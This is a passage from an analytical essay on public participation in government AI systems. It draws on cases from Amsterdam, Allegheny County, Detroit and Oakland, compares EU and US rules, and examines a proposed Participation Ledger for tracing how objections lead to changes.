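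The charge of participation-washing fits Amsterdam only in part. The city altered the model, gave its code to journalists and published the council's advice. But a later summary can turn a sincere consultation into participation-washing. In a shorter listing, Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, the city wrote that the council had "provided valuable input" and left out its advice to stop. Anyone who read only the listing would probably conclude that welfare recipients had supported the algorithm.

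Pandey and Saxena offer an explanation that does not require bad faith, which they call the *legibility trap*. The name refers to the anthropologist James Scott's argument that states simplify the people they govern into categories that officials can administer. An agency records participation as attendance figures, coded comments and audit logs, and it chooses the categories before anybody speaks. A request for better data security fits a category, but a demand that the system should not exist often doesn't, and neither does an account of how the agency has treated people for decades. As a result, the objections that would constrain the agency most are the most likely to be left out of the record.

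Pandey and Saxena also argue, drawing on the philosopher Kelly Oliver, that objecting to mistreatment repeatedly and never getting a real answer harms people by weakening their sense that they can act politically. This would be a harm even if the system later turned out to work well. Their evidence is thin, mainly one Detroit organiser's statement that she was "beyond exhausted".

They develop the argument through three American cases.

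#### Allegheny County: poverty as a sign of risk

Since August 2016, staff who answer the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score for the reported family. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates it from county records. Critics object that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger, because poor families use more public services and so leave more records. A wealthy parent who pays privately for addiction treatment may leave none. The label is also a problem, because the tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, which depends on the decisions of caseworkers and judges as well as on what happens to the child.

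In its published FAQ, the county calls community engagement a priority and mentions six meetings about the project. Pandey and Saxena checked an evaluation of the process and found that the "external stakeholders" were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but no families whose data the tool uses. The ethics review that the county commissioned describes "significant ethical issues in not using" the most accurate measure available, but does not address whether poverty should count as a risk.

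The county argues that screeners, not the tool, decide which calls to investigate, and that the tool uses only data the county already holds. In research that Pandey and Saxena cite, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, and staff reduced it to 9 per cent. That is good evidence for keeping human judgment, but it doesn't address some parents' objections to the score itself.

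#### Detroit: police cameras

Project Green Light links cameras at Detroit businesses to the police, who added facial recognition under a 2017 contract. According to Pandey and Saxena, the police signed the contract without public input or the city council's approval. In September 2020 the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and Councilmember James Tate explained that victims of crime wanted any tool that might bring them justice.

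Pandey and Saxena argue that this turned a claim about racial injustice into one preference among others, which the council could override. Tate might reply that the victims were also Detroit residents and that weighing their interests was his job. A 2021 ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire surveillance technology, but makes an exception for "exigent circumstances". Petty objected that the police would define these circumstances themselves and that the council would approve them in closed session.

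Opponents had no veto, but they won some changes through protest and the courts. In 2019, after protests, the city's police commissioners restricted facial recognition to violent crimes and home invasions and barred its use on live video. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, a Black man whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match, and agreed that police would not arrest anyone based on a match alone.

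#### Oakland: approval before purchase

Oakland set up its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents organised against a planned surveillance centre. Before a city department acquires surveillance technology, the elected council must consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Departments must also report every year on the surveillance technology they use. In 2019, Oakland banned city departments from using facial recognition.

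Pandey and Saxena call this a partial escape from the trap and attribute it to four conditions: a power to refuse that predates any particular consultation, an oversight body outside the agency, a burden of proof on the agency, and annual review. Yet a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission requested. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue those documents.

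The commission cannot veto anything, since the power to refuse belongs to elected councillors. It would rank low on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. Its influence comes from the requirement that the council consider its advice before acting.

### How much 22 documents can show

Pandey and Saxena base their findings on a close reading of 22 documents, including contracts, evaluations, ordinances and meeting records. Both coded every document for who speaks in it, what words describe the public's contribution, how officials justify the decision, where the public's views appear and what is missing. They discussed their disagreements but did not calculate a rate of agreement.

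This method suits a claim about official language. It established that the county used "community" to cover professionals, which interviews with officials might have missed. It is weaker at showing why an objection had no effect, because officials may have argued over the objection about poverty and rejected it without writing any of that down.

The choice of documents is another problem. The researchers meant to include a community document in each case, as a baseline for spotting omissions, but all eight on their Allegheny list come from the county or from evaluators and reviewers. They take the objection about poverty from separate research with families. Their main example of an official record that transforms testimony is Petty's appearance before the Detroit council, but the document they use for it is a local radio station's news report, which quotes Petty directly. The record kept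 the objection, and the council voted against it anyway.

Amsterdam is a useful outside test because only one of the trap's two parts occurred there. The city's own project history includes the Participation Council's call to stop, so documentation did not filter it out. The city still acted only on the objections it could meet without giving up the project. The simplest explanation is that officials had the authority to continue and wanted to. Patients in the AI-Multiply project faced the same limit, since they could add a variable but not change what the model predicted. Both cases fit a plainer version of Pandey and Saxena's claim, which is that organisations accept advice about how to build a system far more readily than advice not to build it.

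Pandey and Saxena say one public system would prove them wrong if good co-design had made its agency answerable to the community without any outside legal authority. They found none in the literature they reviewed. But three chosen cases can't show how often the trap occurs, and they count Oakland's success as displacement of the trap rather than evidence against it. A stronger test would take a random sample of public AI projects, collect every objection from recordings or public comments, and check which ones reached the decision-makers and which got an answer.

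### The case for limits on participants' power

If the Participation Council had held a veto, the city would have saved most of its money and spared some applicants an unnecessary investigation. This is not enough to show that every affected group should have a veto.

Participants can object to the system's purpose without knowing statistics, but they may lack the expertise for some other decisions. Welfare recipients know what an investigation does to a household, but nobody could have learned from personal experience that the model's bias changed direction after reweighting. A panel that controls technical choices therefore needs its own statistician, or should leave those choices to people who have one.

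Six weeks for advice is reasonable before a city launches a system but far too long when staff need to fix a security flaw. Emergency exceptions let staff act sooner but are easy to abuse, as Petty feared in Detroit. An exception could lapse after 30 days unless elected councillors renewed it in public. Urgency can justify acting first and reviewing later, but launching a new model is seldom urgent.

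Some people with a stake in a system do not take part in discussions about it. A child in danger cannot attend Allegheny's meetings, and parents under investigation have interests that may differ from the child's. Amsterdam's 15 council members spoke for around 35,000 welfare recipients, while other taxpayers, who weigh speed and error differently from claimants, paid for the system. An agency has duties to all of them, so it is justified in considering more than the participants' views. But this argument is also convenient for officials, because absent people are not there to contradict those who claim to speak for them.

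The strongest reason to limit participants' power to stop a system is that voters can remove a councillor but not the members of an advisory panel. A panel with a permanent veto could block a programme that most residents had voted for. In Amsterdam, though, elected councillors learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Councillor Elisabeth IJmker felt they were "being informed" rather than asked. Officials who overruled the Participation Council therefore had little basis for claiming that the elected council had told them to.

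The city executive later changed its position somewhat. In its reply to the local audit office, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the executive rejected a ban on algorithms but agreed that high-risk ones should need its approval. It also promised to discuss with the elected council how far the city could rule out bias.

Giving an advisory council the power to pause a system would respect most of these limits. If the council objected to the system's existence, work would stop until elected members had voted in public and given reasons. This would have delayed Amsterdam by a few weeks in 2022. It would not protect a minority that an elected majority is willing to burden, which is why Williams needed a court.

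### What the rules require

European and American rules mostly encourage participation, and where they require it they stop well short of giving anyone a veto.

| Rule | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | An assessment of effects on fundamental rights before a high-risk system's first use | Binding on public bodies and some private ones |
| EU AI Act, Recital 96 | Involving affected groups in that assessment | Suggestion |
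| EU AI Act, Article 95 | Codes of conduct on inclusive teams and stakeholder participation | Voluntary |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 35 | Seeking the views of the people whose data are used, "where appropriate" | Binding, with wide discretion |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Diverse teams, outside feedback, ways to report problems and appeal | Voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Considering affected people's perspectives, where appropriate, when managing risk | Binding on states that ratify it |
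| Council of Europe's HUDERIA method | A stakeholder engagement process within a human rights assessment | Voluntary |

Under Article 27 of the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must describe the process in which it will use the system, the groups likely to be affected, the risks to them, the human oversight, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify a regulator. A tool like Smart Check would very probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare.

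The recital that accompanies Article 27 says that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, but recitals don't create duties by themselves. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required most organisations to involve such representatives as far as possible and to allow six weeks for replies, but the final law left this out. The Act's provisions on inclusive development teams and stakeholder participation in design are in Article 95, which concerns voluntary codes for companies.

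NIST, the US standards agency, built its 2023 framework around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Pandey and Saxena's title replaces "manage" with "absorb". NIST asks organisations to collect and consider feedback from people outside the development team, and to be able to switch off a system that performs badly. The framework has no provision for affected people to demand that a system be switched off. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

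The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA in 2024 as guidance for its convention on AI. HUDERIA gives the most detailed instructions of the three. Assessors identify who is affected, reflect on how their own position might limit their view, set objectives for engagement and choose a method that suits those objectives. States may use an approach other than HUDERIA to meet their duties under the convention.

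Amsterdam would have satisfied most of this. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry on Smart Check, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment, an ethics guide and staff training against automation bias. According to the entry, the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost every sensitive characteristic, though this was the city's view before the pilot results. Dutch law separately requires cities to involve welfare recipients in policy, and Amsterdam had consulted them, but nothing in the table would have obliged the city to take their advice.

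### A record that links advice to changes

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a Participation Ledger that would at least make it harder to lose track of an objection. Software can read the ledger, and outsiders can audit it. Each contribution, such as a label, a workshop comment or a report of harm, gets a permanent identifier and an entry recording the contributor's role, what they consented to and any payment. When developers change the data, model or policy, they must cite the contributions that prompted the change and attach a test that anyone can repeat on later versions. Because entries can only be added, attempts to rewrite the history should be detectable.

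Smart Check shows what such a ledger could and could not have done.

| Council's advice | Change to link to it | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat age as a sign of fraud | The city removes age | Compare wrong flags across age groups in every version |
| Don't use so much personal data for so few cases | The city uses fewer variables | Count errors found per 1,000 applicants screened |
| Stop the experiment | None | None |

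The repeated tests would be valuable because a fix for one version often fails in the next. A standing test by nationality and gender would have shown the reversal as soon as enough checked cases came in. Any fault in the labels would still affect the test results.

The design requires every change to cite a contribution, but it does not clearly require an answer to every contribution. An auditor could search for contributions that led to no change and ask why. It would be better to make the organisation record a decision and its reasons for every contribution, including those it rejects. But Pandey and Saxena would expect a better log to filter objections more efficiently, and Mushkani accepts that organisations might concentrate on filling in fields instead of sharing power.

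Mushkani proposes handling refusals with a "capability voucher", a recorded authorisation that lets a community's representatives ask for a function to be paused or restricted, for instance until the system passes a test. The ledger has no legal force, so the adopting organisation has to agree in advance to honour the voucher, perhaps in a purchasing contract. The Participation Council could have used a voucher to hold up the pilot if the city had made such an agreement. Otherwise, the voucher would only have been a better-documented version of the letter the council sent in March 2022.

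The ledger also provides "participation credits", which an organisation can convert into payment, for example when a test that residents contributed catches a fault in a later version. This could reward work that usually goes unpaid, but it could also tempt people to submit large numbers of trivial tests. A permanent record of who objected could also expose welfare recipients to the agency that pays their benefits. Mushkani suggests using pseudonyms, giving credits to groups and keeping identity details out of public copies.

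No public agency has used the ledger yet. Mushkani used sample entries to check that its format works, and compared its requirements with the published documents of four urban AI projects, including the Montréal image dataset. Three projects described how they recruited people, and one stated the terms of payment. None fully documented which contributions had led to which changes.
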